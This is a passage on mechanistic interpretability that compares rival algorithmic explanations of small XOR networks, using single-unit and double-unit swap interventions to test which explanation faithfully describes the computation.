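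The XOR networks support part of this reply. A neuron with three activation levels can be read as computing "neither" or "not both", but a more detailed description is that it tracks how many inputs are 1. Both readings simplify that count, so they can both be correct, and listing them as rival explanations would exaggerate the problem.

The reply works less well for the two algorithms in the invented network, which describe it at the same level of detail. Each reliably predicts the effect of swapping one of its own units. But "A or B, and not both" gives the wrong prediction when P and Q change together, so it is useful for summarizing some interventions but doesn't correctly describe the whole computation. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on one set of tests carries over to new situations only if those tests have ruled out explanations that would fail there.

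How useful an explanation is also depends on its purpose. A table of the four inputs and their outputs is enough to predict an XOR network's ordinary output, without any of these algorithms. To switch the output off when only A is on, we only need to know that setting R to zero works, whichever algorithm is right. But a reasoning tree is a claim about which intermediate results the network computes and uses. The double swap contradicts a tree for this network with "A or B" as an inner node, even though that tree gives the right output for every input.
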